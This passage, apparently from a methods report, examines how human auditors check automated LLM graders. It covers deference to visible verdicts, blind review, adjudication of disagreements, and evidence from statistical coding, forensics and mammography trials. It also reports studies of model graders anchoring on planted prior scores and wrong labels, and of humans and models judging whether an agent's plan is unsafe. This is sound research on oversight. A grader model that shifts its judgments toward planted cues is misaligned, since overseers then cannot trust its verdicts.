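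Agreement between auditors can mislead in the same way, although it is less sensitive to deference. In the example with 1,300 solutions, the kappa between two blind auditors who err independently on each item would be 0.70. With 50% deference, it would rise to 0.76, even though each auditor would be less accurate.

*More Than Sum of Its Parts*, a 2026 paper on detecting hate speech, tested whether hints from a model had biased its annotators. Kappa between annotators was 0.59 with the hints and 0.57 on 500 fresh samples without them, so the paper concludes that the hints had a negligible influence. The conclusion may be right, but the test is weak. In the example above, 20% deference would raise kappa between auditors by less than 0.01, while raising their kappa with the grader by 0.06. Comparing how often annotators' labels matched the hints, with and without the hints on screen, would have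 been more informative.

### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

A grader can judge a million answers in the time that people take to judge a few hundred. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, devised a way to use both. For a simple average, such as the share of answers that are correct, their estimate is

(grader's pass rate on the large set) − (grader's pass rate − human pass rate on the small audited set).

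They call the part in the second brackets the rectifier. It measures how far off the grader's verdicts are on the audited items, and subtracting it removes the same bias from the large set. The method yields valid confidence intervals however bad the grader is, though a poor grader makes them wider.

That guarantee covers errors in the predictions but assumes that the human labels are correct. If the audited items are a random sample, the grader's two pass rates cancel on average and leave the human pass rate, so any bias in the human labels carries over in full to the estimate.

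Take the earlier grader that passes 60% of a model's answers when only half are correct, and assume that auditors working alone would judge every answer correctly. They pass 50% of the audited sample, the rectifier is 10 points, and the estimate is 50%. If they see the verdicts and defer half the time, they leave half of the grader's mistakes in place and pass 55%. The rectifier shrinks to 5 points and the estimate is 55%. In general, for auditors like these,

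estimate = true share + *d* × (grader's pass rate − true share).

With these labels, the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* would also give 55%.

The confidence interval is even more misleading than the estimate. Its width depends mostly on how much the grader and the auditors disagree, and deference reduces disagreement. With 500 audited answers and a very large number of verdicts, error-free labels give an interval of about 46% to 54%. With 50% deference, the interval is about 52% to 58%, which is narrower and excludes the true value.

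*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) notes that methods of this kind commonly assume error-free human annotation. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They simulated 50,000 items, each with a machine score, and had two imperfect human coders label a random tenth. A standard estimator treated the coders' combined label as the truth. Its 95% intervals for the share of positive items contained the true share in 82% of runs under the most favourable conditions and 43% under the worst. When the researchers estimated how strongly a characteristic of the items was related to the outcome, the intervals never contained the true value. Combining two coders' labels did not solve the problem because both made errors on difficult items.

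Chew and Williams's remedy is to have an expert decide a random subset of the human-labelled items, and to use those decisions to correct the rest. This brought coverage back to about 95%. The subset must include items on which everyone agreed, especially under deference, because a false pass that an auditor has accepted looks exactly like agreement. The remedy also depends on the expert being right, and an expert who sees the verdict and defers to it would bring the bias back.

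The coders in the simulation made errors because items were hard or because the coders themselves were unreliable, and they never saw the machine's score. The simulation therefore tests how human error carries over into an estimator's results, but not how much error showing the verdict causes.

### Accepting a bad batch

Some audits end in a decision instead of an estimate. A team might check a sample of verdicts and use the grader only if they find few enough errors. Statisticians call this acceptance sampling, and a modest loss of vigilance can have a surprisingly large effect on the decision.

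The US National Center for Health Statistics used sampling to check the work of clerks who assigned numerical codes to the medical conditions on death records. A batch held about 2,500 to 3,000 records, and if its sample contained too many errors, the whole batch had to be coded again. In *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, Harris plots the chance of accepting a batch under a plan that checks 90 codes and allows up to 7 errors. The plot compares a perfect checker with one who misses half of the errors.

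If a share *p* of the codes in a batch would strike the checker as wrong, the probability of finding 7 or fewer in a sample of 90 is approximately

P(accept) = Σ C(90, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)⁹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to *k* = 7,

where C(90, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of 90. Take a batch in which 14% of the codes are wrong. A perfect checker has *p* = 0.14 and expects to find 12.6 errors, well above the limit. The sum is 0.053, so the batch gets through about 5% of the time. A checker who misses half of the errors has *p* = 0.07 and expects to find 6.3, which is below the limit. The sum is now 0.706, and the batch gets through about 71% of the time.

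When a batch's error rate is 4% or less, the two checkers are nearly equally likely to accept it. An audit's record of approving good graders is therefore poor evidence that it would reject a bad one.

Missing half of the errors doubles the error rate that a plan tolerates, however large the sample. Harris also describes a larger plan with a sample of 900 and a limit of 45 errors. A perfect checker would almost never accept a batch with 10% errors under this plan. But a checker who misses half of those errors sees an error rate of 5%, which is exactly the limit, and would accept the batch about 54% of the time.

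The calculation leaves out false alarms. This is reasonable for clerks who could see the original code, since Harris reports that they almost never changed a correct code to a wrong one. Blind auditors of a model grader are likely to raise some false alarms, so a team that copies the plan would need to set a higher limit or settle the objections before counting them.

### The rule in diagnostic testing

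Medical researchers have a closely related problem when they evaluate a new test against a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether someone has the disease. In an audit, the grader corresponds to the new test and the human auditor to the reference standard.

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report of a diagnostic accuracy study should contain. One is whether the people who assessed the reference standard had access to the new test's results. STARD is a reporting guideline, so a study can comply even if they had access, as long as it reports this. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* explains the reason for the item more plainly, warning that a known test result may guide a subjective reading of the reference standard, which would make the test look more accurate than it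 is.

Reviewers use QUADAS-2, a tool for rating the risk of bias in published studies, to check whether the people interpreting the reference standard knew the new test's result. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies evaluating the performance*, which covers rapid tests that detect both HIV and syphilis, rated the risk of bias from the reference standard as unclear when a study did not state that its interpreters were unaware of the new test's result. By the same rule, a report that "experts confirmed 96% of the grader's verdicts" would also need to include whether the experts could see those verdicts.

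The last row of the kappa table shows the overstatement. The grader actually fails 80% of bad solutions, but appears to fail 85% when measured against auditors with 50% deference. Blind review understates the rate, at 71.6%, because a correct solution that the grader rightly passes but an auditor wrongly rejects counts as a miss by the grader.

Blind auditors' mistakes are easier to correct for than those of auditors who see the verdict. Choi and colleagues show how to recover a grader's true error rates from imperfect human labels, provided that the grader and the human err independently on work of the same true quality. Under that assumption, an auditor is equally likely to reject a bad solution whether the grader passed or failed it. In the example, blind auditors reject 80% of the bad solutions that the grader passed and 95% of those that it failed, so the assumption is already somewhat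 wrong, as it would be whenever the same solutions are hard for both. With 50% deference, the two figures are 40% and 97.5%, and the assumption is badly wrong.

### Where a single deference rate is too simple

The model assumes that auditors are equally likely to give up a sound objection and a mistaken one, which probably isn't true. An auditor who has watched a program crash is unlikely to drop the objection because the grader passed it, but one with a vague doubt might. We can't tell from the objection rate which objections auditors dropped, as these versions of the running example show.

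| Objections that auditors drop | Wrong solutions caught | False alarms | Objection rate | Mistaken labels per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind review) | 48 | 47 | 9.5% | 59 |
| Half of all objections | 24 | 23.5 | 4.75% | 59.5 |
| 20% of sound ones, 80% of mistaken ones | 38.4 | 9.4 | 4.78% | 31 |
| 80% of sound ones, 20% of mistaken ones | 9.6 | 37.6 | 4.72% | 88 |

The objection rate would be practically the same in the last three audits, but showing the verdict nearly halves the number of mistaken labels in one and raises it by half in another. Showing the verdict can therefore improve the labels if auditors tend to be more confident when they are right. This condition is more plausible for obvious faults, such as crashes, than for subtle ones that leave an auditor with only a vague doubt.

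The model also assumes that a visible verdict can remove objections but never create them. But a grader's explanation might mention a feature that the program lacks, and so lead an auditor to a fault they would have missed. Some people may also object more when they know a machine gave the verdict. *d* is also an average over the auditors on a given team. Beck and colleagues found that people with less favourable views of AI let fewer wrong figures through, so a rate measured with one team may not hold for another.

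Scores need a different version of the model because an auditor can defer partially. Suppose an auditor would have given an essay 6 and the grader gave it 9. If the auditor moves halfway and gives it 7.5, the audit records an error of 1.5 points instead of 3. If every auditor does this, the measured average error is half what it would be in blind review, and the mean squared error, a common measure of how far scores are off, is a quarter.

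## Blind review and how its disagreements are settled

Blind review reduces the deference rate to zero, but only if the verdict stays hidden until the auditor has finished. It also creates more work afterwards. In the running example, blind auditors object to 95 of the 1,000 passes, and someone has to decide in each case whether the auditor or the automated verdict was right.

### The procedure

The team first draws a random sample of graded items that includes both passes and fails. It records the share of each that it sampled so that it can weight the results later.

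Blind review removes the verdict, along with the grader's explanation and anything else that depends on the score. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, compares three ways of hiding one clerk's code from the next. Covering the code on the original form was clumsy, and copying the form was expensive. Having each clerk write on a separate form worked best. Audit software can do the same by keeping the verdicts in a table that auditors can't open. Financial auditors similarly use blank confirmation forms, on which the respondent fills in an amount instead of confirming a printed one.

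Next, the auditors judge the items without consulting one another. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a paper on refining scientific hypotheses with AI, describes a strict version. Its human raters received the exact prompt given to the model grader and saw neither the grader's judgments nor each other's. If the instructions differ, a disagreement may only mean that the person and the grader answered different questions.

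Software then compares the two sets of judgments. This is simple for pass or fail decisions. For scores, the team has to choose how large a gap counts as a disagreement. It should do so before looking at the data, because a generous tolerance will make any grader look good. Finally, an adjudicator settles the disagreements.

Published studies often don't report whether their raters were blind. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, a review of 142 studies, found that 41 reported hiding whether a text came from a model or a person, and 80 gave no information about blinding.

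### How a hidden verdict leaks out

In the running example, all 1,000 solutions are passes, so auditors who know how the team drew the sample know every verdict even when it is hidden. Fingerprint laboratories have the same problem, because professional guidelines require a second examiner to check matches but not other conclusions. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) points out that a check is truly blind only if the checkers receive a mix of conclusions. An even mix of passes and fails hides the verdicts best. If auditors know that three-quarters of the items are passes, they can guess "pass" every time and be right three times out of four.

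The order of the queue can also reveal the verdict. If the software sorts items by score or lists all the fails first, auditors will soon notice. Shuffling the queue prevents this.

File names and labels are harder to clean up. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, reviewers scored answers from three chatbots under codes ending in A, B or C, and each letter stood for the same chatbot on all 40 questions. The paper acknowledges that reviewers might have recognised a chatbot by its style. Because the letters were fixed, a reviewer who recognised a chatbot once could have identified its other 39 answers. This matters in an audit if the auditors know which model's work usually passes. A label such as "attempt 3" also suggests that the grader rejected the first two attempts.

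The verdict can also leak in a less obvious way, through AI assistants. An auditor who never sees the verdict might ask a language model to summarise a long program or look for bugs. If the model's prompt includes the grader's score, the score may affect the model's answers.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured how strongly an earlier score affects a model's judgment. Eight language models rated 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the criteria. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers had picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

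Across 192,000 attempted ratings, the added history lowered the average rating from seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for the largest Llama model. The share of ratings at or above the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. Ratings for code reviews changed much less than those for summaries, factual answers or creative writing. All eight models are well behind the current best models, which may respond differently.

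This may not be anchoring in the strict sense. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave about the same reduced rating whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, which suggests that it reacted more to a record of failure than to the number. But on a summarising task, each extra point in the prior score raised its rating by about a quarter of a point. The study used only failing scores, so it didn't test whether a high prior score would make a model too lenient.

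Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested category labels, using 441 marketing messages that people had labelled for compliance with content rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it worked without the old label and 11.3% when the wrong label was in its prompt. That is a deference rate of about 48%, in the terms of the running example. The researchers then attached wrong labels to the other 219 messages. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched 17 of those (10.2%) to the wrong label.

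Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the history removed the planted labels' net effect on accuracy in the compliance task. The same warning didn't help on a scoring task, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the drop there larger. It is safer to leave the score out of the assistant's prompt.

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six model graders rate identical answers with and without other people's supposed opinions on the question. The opinions moved different graders' ratings in opposite directions, so we also can't assume that a model's ratings always move towards what it was shown. Neither study included human auditors, so we don't know how much of a biased assistant's error would reach the person using it.

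### Dependent and independent checking in official statistics

Decades ago, statistical offices compared blind checking with dependent verification, in which the checker sees the first code, as in verdict-shown review. In blind checking, which they call independent verification, other clerks code the same description without seeing the first code, and a rule determines which code stands.

Sweden took dependent verification more or less for granted until results from the US Census Bureau led its statisticians to test it in 1967. They drew a sample of forms from the 1965 census and had three especially skilled coders code them independently. Where at least two coders agreed, the statisticians treated that code as correct and compared it with the original code and the code after verification.

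In one subsample that Lyberg reports in detail, 19 of 1,147 original codes were wrong for an easy variable, a person's relationship to the head of the household. After checking, 9 were still wrong, so the checkers had removed about 53% of the errors. For a hard variable, a three-digit industry code, 80 of 548 codes were wrong before checking and 53 afterwards, a reduction of only 34%. Statistics Sweden came to use a rule of thumb that half of all wrong codes remain after dependent verification.

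Deference probably explains only part of this. The three skilled coders disagreed among themselves on 14% of the industry descriptions, so some of the "errors" were debatable. Lyberg warns that the figures probably exaggerate how ineffective the checkers were. The comparison also lacked a group of ordinary checkers working blind, who might have missed some of the same errors.

The US National Center for Health Statistics had a similar experience. Harris reports that when a code was wrong, dependent checkers agreed with it in as many as 70% of cases. They also almost never changed a correct code to a wrong one. Usually deferring to the existing code would explain both results. Dependent checking worked better for codes that took little judgment, such as age, sex or place of birth.

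By 1986, independent verification had largely replaced dependent verification at Statistics Sweden. Its advantage is less well established in other fields. OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), a statement of research needs from a US forensic standards organisation, notes that fingerprint guidelines recommend blind checks in several circumstances, although there are no data to support this. It found no complete, well-designed and published comparison of blind and open checking in that field.

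### Deciding by majority

When two people code independently and disagree, neither code is automatically right. The 1960 US census dealt with this by using three coders and accepting any code that at least two of them chose.

The National Center for Health Statistics used the same rule for medical coding. One coder coded a whole batch of records, two others independently coded a sample of it, and a computer compared the results. In a study of death records, all three coders agreed on 90.3% of codes, and those codes were correct 98.5% of the time. When only two agreed, their code was correct just under 80% of the time. Overall, the majority code was correct about 97% of the time.

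The third coder was usually unnecessary. Two coders who agree already form a majority, so two-way verification needs a third only when the first two differ. Harris used the three-way results to estimate how often two coders would agree. When two of the three agreed and one dissented, leaving out one at random would remove the dissenter a third of the time. Adding those cases to the unanimous ones, Harris estimated that two coders would match on more than 93% of codes and that the final codes would still be about 97% correct.

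The agency made the change in 1982, when it had to absorb staff cuts. Two-way verification and smaller samples together cut the annual staff time spent measuring the quality of three medical coding operations by 75%. But the smaller samples also raised the chance of accepting a batch with 10% of its codes wrong from virtually zero to 30%.

A team that copies the two-way system has to decide whether the grader counts as one of the coders. In the running example, suppose every human has the same catch rate and false alarm rate, and their mistakes are independent.

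| Rule for the 1,000 passes | Wrong solutions caught, out of 60 | False alarms | Mistaken labels | Human judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blind auditor decides | 48 | 47 | 59 | 1,000 |
| Grader and auditor each have a vote; a second auditor breaks ties | 38 | 2 | 24 | 1,095 |
| Two auditors vote; a third breaks ties | 54 | 7 | 13 | about 2,110 |

Giving the grader a vote takes little effort and removes nearly all the false alarms, but two people then have to object to overturn a wrong verdict. As a result, the audit catches 38 of the 60 wrong solutions, fewer than a single auditor would. That might suit a team that wants cleaner labels, but not one trying to find the grader's mistakes.

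Real coders would do worse than the table suggests, because the same items are hard for everyone. Majority voting also assumes that the voters are about equally competent. Lyberg repeats an example from Harris in which diagnosis X normally gets code 111, but a later instruction changes this to 123 if diagnosis Y is also present. Two coders who stop reading too early will outvote one who reads on, and the careful coder will be recorded as wrong. US government staff tested whether poor coders were dragging down good ones in practice and rejected the hypothesis, though Lyberg thought it must happen now and then. Similarly, a careful auditor could be outvoted by a hurried auditor and a grader that overlooks the last requirement of a task.

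### Errors that auditors and graders share

Adjudicators usually look only at disagreements, because those are few and obviously need a decision. Errors that the auditor and the grader both made therefore go uncorrected. In the running example, the blind auditors miss 12 of the 60 wrong solutions. Even an adjudicator who makes no mistakes will uphold 48 of the 95 objections and dismiss 47, so the team will report that 4.8% of the passes are wrong when the true figure is 6%.

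Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. When a new test and an older, imperfect one disagree, researchers use a third test to decide which was right and revise the results to match. The US Food and Drug Administration advises against this in its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, because the method assumes that both tests were right whenever they agreed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that statisticians typically don't recommend it.

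In the larger version of the example, with 1,300 solutions, the grader fails 80% of the bad work, but measuring it against the blind auditors' raw labels gives an estimate of only 71.6%. If an infallible adjudicator settles all 155 disagreements, the estimate rises to 84%, which is too high because the 24 errors that the grader and the auditor share count as successes.

Reviewers can often make the same error on particular items. Ulery and colleagues had 169 fingerprint examiners each compare about 100 pairs of prints. The examiners made only six false matches, and no two made the same one, so an independent second examiner would probably have caught them. But they were more likely to miss the same match. One pair came from the same finger, but the known print was badly distorted, and 15 of the 18 examiners who compared the prints concluded that they came from different fingers. The other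 three didn't match them either, so a second examiner would most likely have confirmed the mistake.

Agreement between a grader and several experts doesn't rule out this kind of error. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared a model grader's scores for medical answers with those of three experts and found that they were within one point of each other 95.7% of the time. The paper cautions that this agreement can't show that the grader is free of the experts' bias.

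The solution, as in Chew and Williams's remedy for noisy labels, is to adjudicate some of the agreements as well. The FDA considers this necessary for an unbiased estimate. In the running example, the team could add a random 200 of the 905 passes to which the auditors did not object. About 1.3% of these are wrong, so the adjudicator should find two or three. The estimate is then

*e* = 48/1,000 + (905/1,000) × 1.3% ≈ 6%,

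with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this doesn't require the team to know the auditors' catch rate or false alarm rate.

It requires a very accurate adjudicator. An adjudicator who wrongly rejected 5% of correct solutions, as the auditors do, would find about ten nonexistent errors among the 200 agreements and add roughly 4.5 points to the estimate. This is why the FDA also requires the deciding test to be a reference standard. For code, an adjudicator might need more time than the auditors had, or extra tests that neither the auditors nor the grader had run.

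In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared a cheap model grader called JEV with GPT-6. Human adjudicators, working blind, reviewed the items on which the two graders differed. They also reviewed two sets of agreements, one in which both graders had apparently been wrong and a control group in which both matched the benchmark's label. Li and colleagues warn that another model may share the graders' weaknesses, which makes it a poor choice for finding their shared errors.

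### What the adjudicator should see

Adjudicators may also favour or discount the machine's judgment if they know which one it is. The experiment with Greek teachers suggests that the label alone can change how much of an error people correct. A team that wants to know how often the grader is wrong should therefore hide the source of each judgment from adjudicators.

In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims made in peer reviews, two language models labelled each claim and a person settled their disagreements. The person saw the source material and both labels, which were shown in random order without the models' names. The person could also reject both labels and supply a third, which happened in about one disagreement in ten. Requiring a choice between the two labels would have produced a wrong label in those cases.

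Removing names won't hide who made each judgment if the sample reveals it. When the grader has passed every item in the sample, any "fail" must have come from the human. Explanations can also reveal their author, since a model's prose is often recognisable. If the adjudicator reviews agreements too, there are no opposing judgments to show for those items. The simplest solution to all three problems is to mix disputed and undisputed items and have the adjudicator judge each one without seeing either earlier judgment.

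In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an independent laboratory retested disputed samples without knowing the original results. The paper reports the retest results separately instead of using them to revise its main figures.

An adjudicator who makes a fresh judgment may overlook a fault that an auditor has already found. Seeing both explanations can prevent that. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, an expert read the human's and GPT-5-mini's justifications for 85 conflicting ratings. The expert sided with the human in 47% of cases, sided with the model in 31%, and chose an answer between the two in the remaining 22%, so counting every disagreement as a model error would have been wrong in nearly a third of cases.

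Revealing the source of each verdict eventually helps with tuning, because an engineer who wants to fix the grader needs to know which errors it made and what explanation it gave. That information can stay hidden until the adjudicator has recorded a decision.

The grader under test shouldn't help decide the answer, whatever the adjudicator sees. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people independently reviewed cases where language models and a dataset's labels conflicted. If the two still disagreed after discussion, the answer was decided by a majority of five votes, one each from the two people, the two models and the original label. With only two possible labels, the people's votes cancel out, so the models' answer won whenever both models had rejected the original label. The benchmark then counted that answer as correct. The FDA warns against using a new test's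 result to construct the standard for judging that test.

### What blind review costs

Blind review takes longer because the auditor has to work out an answer instead of checking one. In Sweden in 1965, even dependent verification cost more than 20% as much as the original coding, and independent verification cost more. Independent verification also delayed feedback, so supervisors tended to notice late when a coder's work was getting worse. Delay matters for a grader that supplies training rewards, since the model may learn from the grader's errors before the adjudicator reaches them.

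Blind review also produces more disputes. In the running example, nearly half of the objections are the auditors' own mistakes, and each takes up an adjudicator's time.

Blind auditors don't get any useful evidence the grader found. A team can make up for some of this without revealing the verdict by giving auditors a reference answer, a way to run the program or a tool that counts words. Guerra and colleagues found that model graders gave high ratings to known-correct answers 73.3% of the time without a reference answer and 97.5% with one. People may not benefit as much, but the comparison suggests that auditors may mainly need a better basis for judgment, which doesn't have to be another judge's conclusion.

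Criteria drift is harder to prevent. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine people use a tool that builds automated checks from human grades. The task was to judge how well a language model had extracted names from tweets. Five people wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns.

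The participants needed to see the outputs to work out what they wanted, so they couldn't have written better criteria at the start. One person gave some outputs bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Others doubted their own grades on things like word count, which software can check more reliably.

In a blind audit, drift in an auditor's standards can look like an error by the grader. If an auditor becomes more lenient halfway through, later disagreements will include work that the grader failed under the original rules. The team can reduce this by having auditors practise on separate items and then settling the written criteria before starting the real sample. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study suggested looking at at least 20 examples before choosing criteria. If the criteria change, the grader has to apply the new version before anyone compares the results.

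Practice won't make auditors perfectly consistent. When Statistics Sweden gave coders the same material again after a break, some changed more than 10% of their codes, and even the experts whose codes were treated as correct varied considerably. Repeating a few early items near the end of the queue would show how much an auditor's standards have shifted. Shuffling the queue would at least spread the shift evenly over passes and fails.

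## Reviewing with the verdict, or part of it, on screen

In blind review, auditors spend a lot of effort on disagreements where the grader was right. If they could see the verdict, they might drop some of their mistaken objections. The verdict might also save them time, and an explanation that names a fault shows them where to look. The danger is that they will also drop sound objections.

### When giving way improves the decision

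If a blind auditor and the grader would disagree on whether a solution passes, one of them must be right. Deferring to the grader corrects the auditor's mistake if the grader is right, but introduces a mistake if the auditor is right. An auditor who defers indiscriminately therefore becomes more accurate only if the grader is right in more than half of these disagreements.

In the symbols of the deference model, the grader is right and the auditor wrong on a share (1 − *e*)·*f* of its passes, and the reverse is true on a share *e*·*c*. Deference helps if

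(1 − *e*)·*f* > *e*·*c*, which is the same as *e* < *f* / (*c* + *f*).

With a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the break-even threshold is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. The grader in the running example is wrong on 6% of its passes, almost exactly at that threshold, so 50% deference halves its measured error rate but barely changes the accuracy of the final labels. With other graders, the same deference would raise or lower that accuracy considerably.

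| Grader's true error rate on its passes | Catches lost per 1,000 | False alarms avoided | Mistaken labels, blind | Mistaken labels, 50% deference | Objection rate, blind → 50% deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 24.5 | 53 | 36.5 | 6.5% → 3.25% |
| 6% | 24 | 23.5 | 59 | 59.5 | 9.5% → 4.75% |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 80 | 140 | 20% → 10% |

A team needs to know roughly how good its grader is before it can tell whether showing the verdict will help. An audit with the verdict shown is a poor way to find out, and a small blind audit beforehand would be more useful.

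The condition also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a missed false pass does five times as much harm as a wrongly rejected solution, the threshold becomes *f* / (5*c* + *f*), or about 1.2%, and few graders of difficult work are that accurate.

Auditors can beat these thresholds if they drop mistaken objections more readily than sound ones. They would have to be more than four times as ready to drop the mistaken ones with the 20% grader, but only slightly more ready with the 6% grader.

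*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared human answers with those of Anthropic's Sonnet model on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. Three people answered each question unaided, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The human answer was right and Sonnet's was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always copying Sonnet would therefore have raised accuracy only from 62.5% to 65.3%, while always knowing which of the two to believe would have raised it to 78.0%.

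People rarely get near that upper figure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams were more likely to outperform both when the people were already better than the AI, or when the AI did only part of the task.

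### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that showing the verdict can help comes from breast cancer screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to AI-supported screening or to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each examination without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

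*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which the AI gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10 rather than a simple verdict of "cancer" or "no cancer". About a tenth of examinations fell at each level. The radiologists could see this score from the start, both in their worklist and beside the image. The AI could also circle suspicious areas and score each one, but the software hid these marks until the radiologist had read the image and turned them on.

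| Risk score | Radiologists who read the examination | Marks on the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | None |
| 8–9 | One | Available after a first look |
| 10 | Two, the second of whom saw the first one's assessment | Available after a first look |

The software also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations. Radiologists had instructions to call these women back for more tests unless the AI's finding was obviously false, so a callback was the default.

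The trial therefore tested a visible score, delayed marks, a rule about who gets a second reader and an instruction about the riskiest cases as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the benefit. No group of radiologists followed the same rules with the score hidden. Lång says in Allegretto's trade-press article, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that her team is running the same AI on the control group's examinations to see how radiologists without AI handled the ones it rates as risky. That comparison should come closer to isolating the AI's influence on the readers.

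The radiologists saved time because most examinations needed only one of them, not because they read faster. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings with AI support and 109,692 without, a reduction of 44.2%.

Radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than the 262 found in the control group. But the rates that Gommers and colleagues report imply that only about 11 fewer cancers came to light between screenings, with about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might not have caused symptoms for years. Finding those early may be very valuable, but it is not quite the same as catching errors that would soon have become apparent.

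Despite these reservations, the trial shows that people can work with a visible AI score and make better decisions overall. Laboratory examination of tissue established who had cancer, so the trial could measure the AI's error rate without using their decisions. Most teams that audit a grader have no such independent answer and rely on the auditors' labels.

### When the displayed category is wrong

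In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied what happens when an AI's suggestions are wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

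| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the most experienced group of radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, resisted wrong suggestions best. They still got fewer than half of the images with wrong suggestions right. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that made an image look more worrying than it was.

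A radiologist who copied every suggestion in the set of 40 would have scored 70%. By the table's figures, the inexperienced group scored about 62%, the middle group about 64% and the most experienced group about 71%. The first two groups did worse than they would have by copying every suggestion, because they rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones.

As in the emissions experiment, there was no unaided group, so some of the 12 images may have been hard to read even without the AI. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, cautions against applying the figures to everyday practice because the AI was simulated. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a system that radiologists would use, and with more time readers might have learned to distrust it.

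*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined brain scans from 20 cases with and without AI findings. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they worked without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With so few readers, the difference between the groups is only suggestive. But the inexperienced readers' results show that a false fail can lead people to object when they otherwise wouldn't have, which the simple deference model leaves out.

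Two planned experiments with teachers would bring the same comparison closer to the auditing of graders. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) would have about 500 teachers grade short pieces of work without AI, 500 with a suggested grade, and 500 with a suggested grade and a short reason for it. Some of the suggestions would be wrong. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) would have 3,000 teachers mark work, a third without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant that the researchers had set up to be either fair or harsh. The two registrations, last updated in October 2025 and January 2026, list no results.

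### What to show: the DeepMind experiments

An automated verdict usually includes a label or score, an explanation, and the evidence that the explanation relies on. It may also include the grader's confidence. A team can show any of these parts and hide the rest. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran the most informative test of these choices, using a task that closely resembles auditing a grader.

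The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained raters had checked each sentence, and the study treated their majority decision as the truth. An AI fact-checker then split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and labelled the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common label as its verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that label.

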